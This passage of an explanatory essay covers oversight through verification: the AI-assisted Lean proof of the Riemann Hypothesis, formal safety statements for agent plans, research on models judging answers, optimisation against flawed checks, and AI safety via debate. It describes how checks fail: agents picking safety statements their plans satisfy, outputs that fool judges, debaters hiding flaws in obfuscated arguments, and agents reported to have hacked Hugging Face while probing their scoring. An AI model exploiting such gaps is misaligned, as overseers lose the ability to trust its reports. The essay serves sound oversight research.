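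Assumptions can have the same problem. On 29 November an organisation called Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions. Its Lean proof takes three theorems from the literature as axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check found exactly those three, but somebody still had to confirm that they match the theorems cited. If a mistake made one of the axioms false, Lean could prove anything from it.

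### How many claimed proofs have been confirmed

According to the website MLQ.ai, as relayed in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, by 30 November the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 claimed proofs, the one for the Riemann Hypothesis. The other proofs may still be correct. The 12 must be a selection, since OpenAI alone released hundreds of results in October.

The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that AI had driven the cost of generating ideas "down to almost zero", so the bottleneck was now verifying and evaluating them, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. Alpöge's proof partly fits this description. Checking its logic took a day, so that step was hardly a bottleneck, and confirming the statement was easy because the library already contained a statement of the theorem. When a theorem uses unfamiliar definitions,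 a specialist has to read and test them, and faster kernels don't speed up that work.

### Making the proof readable

Volunteers first tried to shorten Alpöge's proof by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. This removed only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. ITHome reports that the final argument takes up just 6.6% of the code. The rest develops the mathematics it relies on, much of which is well established but missing from Mathlib.

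On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two rewritten versions, one of about 300,000 lines meant to be readable and one of about 76,000 lines meant to be short. At a minute per line, a person could read the short one in under eight months. Sernau said he expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then repackaged it. He also replaced some parts with completely different arguments.

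Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation for both versions. Nobody had to understand the original proof fully to know that the short one still worked, because the kernels could check the proof again. Each simplification is a search problem with a fast check. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that rechecking makes it safe to keep simplifying.

Lean's kernel can't check explanations in ordinary language, so any of them could misdescribe the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, working with several AI models, wrote an account whose second version has 265 pages and is still incomplete. Two longer reconstructions have 1,155 and 1,687 pages. srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that a team in Zagreb also published an account of the whole proof with help from its own AI system. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri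 umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note on the main argument on 2 December.

Root.cz reported around the start of December that there had been no full independent human review. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, and that its president told the BBC they date from "a pre-AI era".

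### What checking without understanding leaves out

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and if the proof is correct, those that rest on no other unproven assumption are now theorems. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, according to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. People who understand a proof can extend it, start new areas of mathematics or make further conjectures.

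Tao argues that the slow work of proving a theorem by hand has valuable side effects. Researchers become experts, find new directions and record dead ends that others can learn from. An AI system can prove a result without any of these benefits. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* gives an example of what people can add afterwards. OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page.

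Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand, according to New York Times reporting reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* That seems too harsh a judgment of the release, since anyone could check the files and a wrong proof would have done little damage. Conrad's standard makes more sense for work that people act on. An engineer who installs a verified control program without understanding it can't predict what it will do when conditions fall outside the specification.

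The loss may also be temporary. Axiom Math announced its extension nine days after Alpöge's release, while the readable accounts were still incomplete. But if AI systems also do most of the extending, people could fall further behind the work they are supposed to oversee.

### Could a kernel check that a plan is safe?

A kernel that contains no number theory accepted a proof that its human author only partly understood. So a weak checker can oversee a much more capable maker if the task has a formal statement and the maker supplies the certificate. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. But Understanding AI argues that this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Either way, an overseer will also want to know about properties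 that nobody has stated formally, such as whether a plan is safe.

A formal version might look like this:

for every situation w in W and every time t up to T, the state that the plan leads to from w at time t is not in B.

Here W is the set of starting situations to consider, B is the set of harmful states, and a model of the world gives the state at each time. If an agent supplied a proof, a kernel could check it however complicated the plan was. People would have to vouch for W, B and the model.

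Suppose an agent writes the control program for a hospital drug pump and proves that the pump never delivers more than 10 units in an hour. The hospital can rely on this without reading the program, as long as the real pump behaves like the model used in the proof. But even 8 units could be too much for a patient who is unusually small or is getting the same drug from a second pump. To cover these cases, the hospital needs a formal model of the patient, which is much harder to get right than a model of the pump.

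| Claim | What the formal statement has to define | What people still have to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann Hypothesis | Complex numbers and the zeta function | That one sentence and some standard definitions are right |
| VP ≠ VNP | Circuits, their size and how it grows | That each definition matches Valiant's |
| The pump never delivers more than 10 units an hour | The pump, its clock and its program | That the real pump matches the model, and that 10 units is the right limit |
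| This plan is safe | The world, the possible situations and every kind of harm | Almost everything that made the question hard |

A safety statement can also be true only because the conditions that define W contradict each other, which leaves W empty and makes every plan count as safe. Overseers can guard against this by asking for one realistic situation that belongs to W. They can also take plans that caused accidents and check that the statement classifies them as unsafe, much as Sutherland tested the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis through its consequences. These tests work only for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

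If the agent writes the safety statement itself, it may choose one that its plan happens to satisfy. Overseers can avoid this by writing the statement first, as Loeffler and Stoll did. But their statement may still leave something out, like the map that didn't show the closed bridge. Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't have this weakness, because it includes everything mathematicians wanted the proof to show.

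Overseers can still get strong guarantees about narrower claims, such as "this program never moves more than $10,000 out of this account," which is easy to state formally. The account's owner wants to know something closer to "this program never does anything I would regret," but nobody can state that formally, just as Wentworth could not write down a test for the best refrigerator.

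## Language models that check answers: measuring the gap

Lean's kernel checks proofs exactly, but it only works on formal statements. For most questions people ask a language model, the easiest available check is to have the same model or another one evaluate the answer. These evaluations are sometimes wrong, and researchers have found that how much they help varies a lot between tasks and models.

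### The gap and its formula

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models answer each question many times and then score the answers. They measured how much the average answer improved when they gave more weight to the high-scoring ones. This improvement is the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

- f is the model that produces the answers, and g is the model that judges them. They can be the same model.
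- J(f) is the average true quality of f's answers. If answers are simply right or wrong, it is the share that are right.
- û_g(x, y) is the score that g gives to answer y for question x.
- w turns scores into weights. In most of the experiments, it is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so low-scoring answers drop out.
- f[w(û_g)] is the reweighted source of answers. It gives each answer with a probability proportional to f's own probability times the weight.

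Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right four times. It then checks its answers and keeps three of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. The gap is the rise in the share of right answers, from 40% to 75%, or 35 percentage points. If the model kept answers at random, the gap would be zero on average. Since a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In this example, the relative gap is 35/60, or about 58%.

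The find-check gap is the difference between the work needed to find a solution and the work needed to check one. The generation-verification gap depends on the particular model, so a problem that is easy to check can have no gap if the model checks it badly.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same term differently, to mean the share of questions where the model produced at least one right answer minus the share where the check picked a right one. A better check makes this number smaller but makes Song and colleagues' gap larger. Below, the term has Song and colleagues' meaning.

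### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, and a perfect check recognises success, then n attempts produce a recognised success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Reaching 99% takes 228 attempts. With a perfect check to identify the correct answer, the agent can therefore solve nearly every such problem by making enough attempts.

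*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains why this is less promising than it looks. The checks available in coding and reasoning, such as unit tests (small automatic tests of a program) and language models acting as judges, accept some wrong answers.

Suppose a check accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 are right and the check accepts 180 of them. It also accepts 490 of the 9,800 wrong ones. Only 180 of the 670 accepted answers are right, or about 27%. If the check accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the general formula is

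share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts increase the chance that at least one answer passes, which is already 99.9% after 100 attempts, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

Accepted answers are more often right when the generator is better, just as a bug-finding model's reports are more often right when the software has many flaws. If the generator succeeds 20% of the time, about 82% of accepted answers are right, but if it succeeds 0.1% of the time, fewer than 2% are. A stricter check also helps, but at a 2% success rate, it can accept only about 0.2% of wrong answers if 90% of accepted answers are to be right.

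Repeating the check has the same limit as adding more Lean kernels, because the errors may not be independent. If the errors were independent, 99% of the answers that passed three runs would be right. But if 1% of wrong answers are convincing enough to pass every run, and the others pass each run about 4% of the time, only about 60% would be right.

### Which tasks and models show a gap

Song and colleagues tested models from seven families that had not had the extra training that turns such models into assistants. Each model gave 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. On school and competition mathematics, almost no checking method helped the smallest models, even though they got some answers right. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with training computation, as long as the model explained its reasoning before giving a score.

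They also had some models judge other models' answers. Larger judges helped more, but each judge helped less when the answers came from a larger model, because a larger model's mistakes are harder to spot. A small model checking a larger one didn't always produce any improvement. This is discouraging for oversight by weaker systems, although the models tested are now old.

A model may gain little from checking answers even when a problem is easier to check than to solve. Sudoku on boards of any size is a standard example of such a problem. Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four puzzles. To check a solution, a model must confirm that each row, column and two-by-two block contains the numbers 1 to 4, and that the given numbers haven't changed. Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained practically nothing from checking, while the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose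 from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller models could presumably have stated the rules but couldn't apply them reliably.

On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, including one that answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model has either learned a fact or hasn't, so having it check its own answer adds little.

A model can also train on the answers that pass its own check. Wei's claim that AI will learn whatever is easy to verify assumes that the check is good enough to learn from, and here the model does the checking. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap fell to nearly zero after two or three rounds of this training. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts fell. Song and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't recognise rare right answers, so the training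 led them to stop giving those answers.

### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models could check facts better than they could state them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They trained eight models on these sentences and tested them repeatedly along the way. At first the models could neither state a fact nor recognise it. Later they could usually tell whether a proposed answer was right, but still couldn't produce it. With more training, most could do both, and the gap closed.

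After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the old answers much faster than the ability to recognise them. When new sentences changed the answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted the old one too. A model with outdated knowledge may therefore be poor at checking whether an answer is still current.

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control the training data of large commercial models, so they tested the models on public records that get different amounts of coverage. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 did well on stock-market closing prices, which many sources repeat, and poorly on old lottery numbers. Basketball scores were in between. For games around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time when someone proposed it, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

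Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about such a score and Alice is right. If they ask GPT-5.4 about each of their scores separately, it accepts only Alice's about 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. This is much more useful than asking it for the score, though some of the advantage comes from having only two scores to choose between.

Davidson and colleagues' result is compatible with Song and colleagues' result on trivia because the two teams measured different things. Song and colleagues asked models to pick out their own mistakes, which the models would presumably rate as plausible. Davidson and colleagues supplied wrong answers that the models hadn't produced. Song and colleagues' test is more relevant to an agent working alone, while Davidson and colleagues' test is closer to what happens when a person brings two competing claims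 to a model.

### Can the 2026 models pick out their own successes?

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) studied agents that type commands to do computer tasks such as configuring a server or repairing a program. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a consumer device, attempted each task 32 times. Several models then read the records of each task's attempts and chose the one they judged most likely to have succeeded.

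On a set of 100 tasks, random choices succeeded 42.0% of the time, and perfect choices would have succeeded 85.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's choices succeeded 54.2% of the time, and those of GLM-5.2, a much larger model, succeeded 64.6% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B therefore achieved 28% of the possible improvement over random choice, and GLM-5.2 achieved 53%. On a harder set of 89 tasks, these shares were 41% and 65%.

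On one task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of 32 attempts successful when only one had succeeded. GLM-5.2 picked the attempt that had succeeded.

Another small model, Tmax-9B, solved 55.1% of the 100 tasks on its first attempt, compared with 72.8% for GLM-5.2. With 32 attempts and a perfect check, Tmax-9B would reach 84.0%, above GLM-5.2's single-attempt score. But small models choosing among Tmax-9B's attempts achieved at most 47% of the possible improvement, which would bring it to about 69%. Most of the small model's possible gain from extra computation therefore depends on a good check from a source other than small models.

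*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) distinguishes three causes of failure when a model writes its own tests. There may be no right answer among the candidates, the tests may not separate right answers from wrong ones, or some tests may separate them but be ignored by the rule for combining results. More attempts help only with the first. In Suvarna and colleagues' 100 tasks, the first cause accounts for 15 percentage points of failure, and GLM-5.2 lost another 20 by choosing badly. The judges in that experiment only read the records, and a judge that ran its own tests might do better.

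### Judging mathematical proofs

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues argued that models can produce better work than they can understand. The models they tested matched or outperformed people at producing text and images, but did worse on questions that tested understanding, including questions about the models' own output. Because the study compared models with people, it didn't show that models are worse at judging answers than at producing them.

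*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison. In it, models judged 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, all written by language models and assessed by mathematicians. The table shows the results for four models. Its last two columns apply the formula for accepted answers, assuming first that half of the submitted proofs are valid and then that 2% are.

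| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are valid, if half are valid | The same, if 2% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 75% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 73% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 65% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 61% | 3.1% |

Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were hard to judge, so these models would probably do better on ordinary proofs. Newer models may also do better. Still, an agent that searched for a difficult proof and relied only on one of these models to check it would mostly find convincing but incorrect proofs.

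Some correct verdicts also had bad reasons behind them. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but that figure falls to 55.1% if we count only the rejections that properly explained what was wrong.

Models that were good at writing proofs were not reliably good at judging them. Across 11 models on 31 doctoral-level problems, the rank correlation between the two skills was only 0.21, which is too weak to mean much with so few models. Better provers tended to reject more invalid proofs, but several also rejected more valid ones. GPT-5.5, the best prover, rejected 95 valid proofs in the full set, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or notation choice as a serious error.

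### Combining several weak checks

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that combines the judgments of 33 open models, each unreliable on its own. Weaver has almost no correct answers to check the judges against, so it estimates how reliable each judge is from how often the judges agree.

In a simplified version, three judges, A, B and C, make independent errors, and each is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If the judges are better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits these numbers: 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. For example, A and B are both right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time and both wrong 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time, so they agree 74% of the time. The accuracies can be calculated this way without knowing which answers are right. Weaver uses a more general version of this calculation,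 then gives more weight to the more accurate judges.

The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times, on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Its first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer raised this to 72.2%. Choosing the answer by an unweighted average of ten highly ranked judges reached only 69.1%, while Weaver reached 87.7%. A perfect check would have reached 91.9%, so Weaver achieved about 82% of the possible improvement over the first answer.

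Three of the four sets are multiple choice, where a model may reach the right option by bad reasoning, and even a perfect check in this experiment confirms only that the chosen option is right. Weaver also had trouble with a harder set of competition problems because few candidate answers were right, as the formula for accepted answers would predict.

Weaver's calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent once you know whether the answer is right. This isn't quite true, because the judges shared biases on hard questions, so adding more judges helped less and less.

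Kong and colleagues' results show how strongly errors can be related. They trained a proof checker that accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23% of invalid ones. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted only proofs that passed every time. This procedure accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and 15% of invalid ones. If the runs had been independent, it would have accepted only 19% of valid proofs and fewer than one in 100,000 invalid ones, so the eight runs mostly gave the same verdict on each proof. The test used only 94 proofs, but the difference from independent runs is far too large to be due to chance.

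Making each judgement easier may be more effective. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a method in which one step proposes possible errors in a solution and another decides whether each is real and serious. With the same model as judge, this raised a standard measure of accuracy from 0.68 to 0.90. The measure is the chance that the judge ranks a random good case above a random bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. The method can still miss a flaw if the first step doesn't propose it. Debate between AI systems gives a second system a reason to look for such flaws.

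### What happens when a generator is optimized against an imperfect check

Many tasks have better and worse answers instead of right and wrong ones. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that selecting outputs by an approximate judgement of quality raises their expected quality without guaranteeing a good result. The usual method, best-of-N, is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score.

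Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a formula for how much this helps. Let G be an answer's true quality and P the score it gets from the check, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If G and P follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected quality of the chosen answer is

E[G of the chosen answer] = ρ × E[max(P₁, …, P_N)].

The result follows because each answer's quality equals ρ times its score plus a remainder that averages zero and is independent of the score. Choosing the answer with the highest score doesn't change the remainder's average, so the chosen answer's expected quality is ρ times its expected score.

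The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Using a perfect check to choose among 100 attempts therefore raises quality by about 2.5 standard deviations, while using a check whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality raises it by about 1.25. A perfect check would need only about six attempts for a gain of 1.25, and the weaker check would need about two million for a gain of 2.5.

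In this model, more attempts always help, though each adds less than the one before. They can do harm when the model's assumptions don't hold. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the full score of 1 because of a flaw in the check. The other answers have a true quality drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the check scores them perfectly.

| Attempts | Chance that a worthless answer wins | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
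|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The score keeps rising while the true quality peaks at about 30 attempts and then collapses. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that more computation was helping. A spot check of 100 random answers would probably also miss the flaw, since it would have only about a 10% chance of including a worthless answer. Spot-checking the answers that the search selects would work much better.

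Reddy M and Karmakar found that having more candidates can improve or worsen the final choice, depending on the check. They experimented with small programs, where running a program shows its true quality. One check ran the programs, and another predicted their quality from superficial features. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 2,048, choosing by running them raised the average quality from 0.08 to 0.83. With the superficial check, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, though the predicted quality kept rising. In a larger family of programs, quality levelled off instead of falling.

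They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs and judge them without running them. When it chose between two candidates, its choices were 84% as good as those made by running the tests. With 32 candidates, this fell to 73%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, the figure fell only from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. This suggests that better judges' choices get worse by less as the number of candidates grows, at least up to 32.

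The paper is a preprint, and several of its predictions failed. In particular, the ordinary correlation between a judge's scores and true quality was a poor predictor of how well real judges would do. Some judges had a correlation of only about 0.12 but still achieved 74% of what a perfect check would, because they ranked the best answers well. The formula is therefore better for understanding the problem than for forecasting a particular system's performance.

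A judge can overrate an answer even when the model that wrote it was not trying to deceive. A model asked to write code that would fool the judge mostly wrote code that worked. But among 32 honest attempts at the same task, the judge often greatly overrated one. A search that keeps the highest-scoring attempt will tend to find these overrated answers.

Training puts more pressure on a check than selection does, because each round makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's training experiments, the score from a fixed, learned check rose while the true reward fell by 90%. When they kept updating the check with real test results for 10% of the outputs, the true reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed check. Overseers who can verify some of the outputs can therefore use those results to keep a learned check from drifting too far from the true reward.

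An agent may also study the check itself. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 appeared to want to understand how they were being scored.

### What a check does for an agent's power

A good check lets an agent achieve more by using more computation. Suppose an agent has many goals, each of which it can reach only with a right answer. It produces a right answer 2% of the time and can make 100 private attempts per goal. Its effective power over these goals is 0.02 if it acts on its first answer without checking, and 0.87 if it has a perfect check, even though it is no better at producing answers.

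The usefulness of the check that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones depends on what happens when the agent tries a wrong answer. If failures do little harm and are easy to recognize, the agent can try every accepted answer. About seven of its 100 answers pass, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of them is right. In this case the flawed check is almost as useful as a perfect one, because it reduces the number of real trials from 100 to about seven. A laboratory that tests chemicals by computer before trying a few of them on cells benefits in the same way.

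If the agent can act only once, its effective power is about 0.27. Over 1,000 such tasks, it would deliver an answer that passes the flawed check about 999 times, and about 730 of those answers would be wrong. Overseers who relied on the same check would record a success rate of 99.9%.

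## Debate before a weaker judge: checking work one could not have done

An overseer who can't find the flaws in an AI system's work can ask a second AI system to look for them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed making this a game. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, people can judge answers they could not have produced themselves.

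### Narrowing a claim to one step

Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 63. The right answer is 18, but a debater, Alice, says 19. The judge can add and can check whether one small number is prime, but has no time to check all 64. At each move, Alice must say how much of her count falls in each half of the range. Her opponent, Bob, then picks the half he says is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Half that Bob disputes |
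|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 in 0–31, 8 in 32–63 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 in 32–47, 4 in 48–63 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 in 48–55, 3 in 56–63 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 in 56–59, 1 in 60–63 | 56–59 |
| 56–59 | 2 | 1 in 56–57, 1 in 58–59 | 56–57 |
| 56–57 | 1 | 0 for 56, 1 for 57 | 57 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 57 is prime. The judge divides 57 by 3, gets 19, and declares Bob the winner. Putting the extra prime somewhere else would not have helped her, because the counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. If she had said 18 and divided it honestly, Bob would have found nothing to dispute.

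Doubling the range adds only one move. For the first 2⁴⁰ numbers (about 1.1 trillion), the debate takes 40 moves, and the judge still tests a single number.

Arguments in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. Bob says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function and cites the documentation of a library it uses. Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

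### What perfect debaters could prove

To compare debates with complexity classes, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H. The table shows what H can decide about a question q with different kinds of help.

| Help for the judge | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One adviser supplies x | For some x, H accepts (q, x) | NP |
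| Alice supplies x, then Bob supplies y | For some x, H accepts (q, x, y) whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob alternate for polynomially many moves | Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob does | PSPACE |

An adviser's certificate can show that some plan works, and adding Bob lets the judge also test claims that no plan does. In a debate about the tour of Sweden, Alice could claim that Helsgaun's route was the shortest, and Bob could win only by producing a shorter one. The judge would add up the distances, without needing the proof that took 85 processor-years.

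The result for PSPACE follows from a standard theorem that every PSPACE question can be rewritten in the form "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ …", with a polynomial-time test at the end. Alice chooses the values after "there is" and Bob chooses those after "for every", so with perfect play Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes. If P = NP, a debate with a fixed number of moves would add nothing, because the judge could work out the result alone.

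A single adviser can also be enough if the judge asks random questions. Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that a polynomial-time judge can check any PSPACE claim this way. But his method uses the details of the computation it checks, and nobody can write out human judgement as a program. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem fails when part of the test is a black box. Competition between two debaters avoids this problem because the judge only has to answer the question on which they finally disagree.

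### What the PSPACE result assumes

Perfect play can require unlimited computation. To debate how many primes have up to 1,000 binary digits, Alice would need to know the count, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps to compute it. They call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach that level.

The judge must also be right about the final step, and being right about most possible final steps isn't enough. People often take 91 for a prime, although it is 7 × 13. Suppose a judge makes only this mistake. In a debate about how many primes there are from 0 to 127, Alice can add one to the true count and always put the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Even if Bob challenges the false count at every step, the debate ends at 91, where the judge wrongly agrees with Alice. She can win this way every time, although the judge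 is wrong about only one of the 128 numbers.

This makes shared human biases more dangerous than random mistakes. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges, which would help if only a few people made the mistake about 91. They also worry that judges will favour what they already believe or lose track of long debates.

Debate requires some evidence that the debaters can't fake. If two systems disagree about how a hidden coin landed and nobody will ever uncover it, the judge learns nothing from their debate. The debaters should also be about equally strong, since otherwise the stronger one may lie in ways the other can't refute. Developers can match their strength by using two copies of one model, but the copies may overlook the same flaws.

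Random processes cause another difficulty. If Alice simulates 100 fair coin tosses and reports heads every time, each toss is plausible on its own, though the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Bob can't win by pointing to one impossible step.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules in response. For instance, a debater could use an ambiguous phrase and decide later what it had meant. To counter this, the researchers added a rule that lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of speaking. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. Human debaters can only imitate this procedure, but a language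 model is easy to copy.

They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a fast primality test, so he knows she is wrong. But neither of them knows the factors, and to win Bob has to keep choosing a range that contains one. If he could do that, he could break an RSA key of that size.

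In the debate about primes up to 63, Bob could count the primes in each half. Here he knows the argument has a flaw but has no practical way to locate it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that his own proof is much easier to examine than Alice's. They found the physics questions in their experiments more worrying. In debates about icebergs or a ball on a string, dishonest debaters could build long arguments in which no early step showed where the mistake was. Honest arguments on the same questions were also long, and one error could ruin them too.

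Random checks hardly help the judge when a single flaw can sink an argument. Suppose a million-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one flaw. If the judge checks 1,000 random steps and finds no mistake, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.025%. Random checks help much more if an argument can fail only when many steps are wrong. With 10,000 flaws among the million steps, 1,000 random checks would miss all of them only about once in 23,000 attempts.

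The debaters may know the answer through concepts that the judge lacks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument which is short for an AI system can become too long to write out when every step has to make sense to a person. If the length were cubed, for example, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. The debaters then have to explore the long version without writing it out in full, which lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw in it.

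Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may toss coins and has a small chance of error. In complexity terms, realistic debaters may therefore give the judge little more than a single adviser who supplies a certificate would. Debate could still save the judge a lot of reading.

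### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out every step in a form that a person could check. Bob goes through the whole argument, which might have a million steps, and names one he says is wrong. The judge examines only that step. An honest debater can win in polynomial time even if the opponent has unlimited computation.

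Debate could work for a long contract, where a person would read one disputed sentence instead of several hundred pages. It doesn't work if the full argument is too long to write. The paper lists that case as an open problem, and *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) makes the same criticism.

People don't always agree about a step, so the paper includes a second version of the protocol for uncertain judgements. Its example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study because its method is flawed, and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree with her. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with her prediction. When the argument needs a random choice, each debater contributes a random number and the protocol combines the two, so Alice can't make 100 coin flips all come up heads.

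Small errors in Alice's predictions could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that changing every probability of a human answer by at most some small amount changes the probability of the final result by at most K times that amount. The required number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with K² and can be more than anyone could collect. With the constants printed in the protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million human answers about the disputed step. Proofs of this kind seldom aim for small constants, so a practical version might need far fewer.

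### Letting the critic be unsure

In prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, Alice divides her claim into parts without having to write out the whole argument. Bob gives a probability that each part is true, but he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses if she is wrong. The debate continues on that part until a person can judge what remains.

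Suppose Alice's claim has 12 parts, all necessary, and exactly one is false. Bob is certain of this, but neither debater knows which part it is. He can consistently say that the claim as a whole is false and that each part has an 11/12 chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and says that Bob's probability is too low, she gains 1/12 in 11 cases out of 12 and loses 11/12 in the other, so on average she gains nothing.

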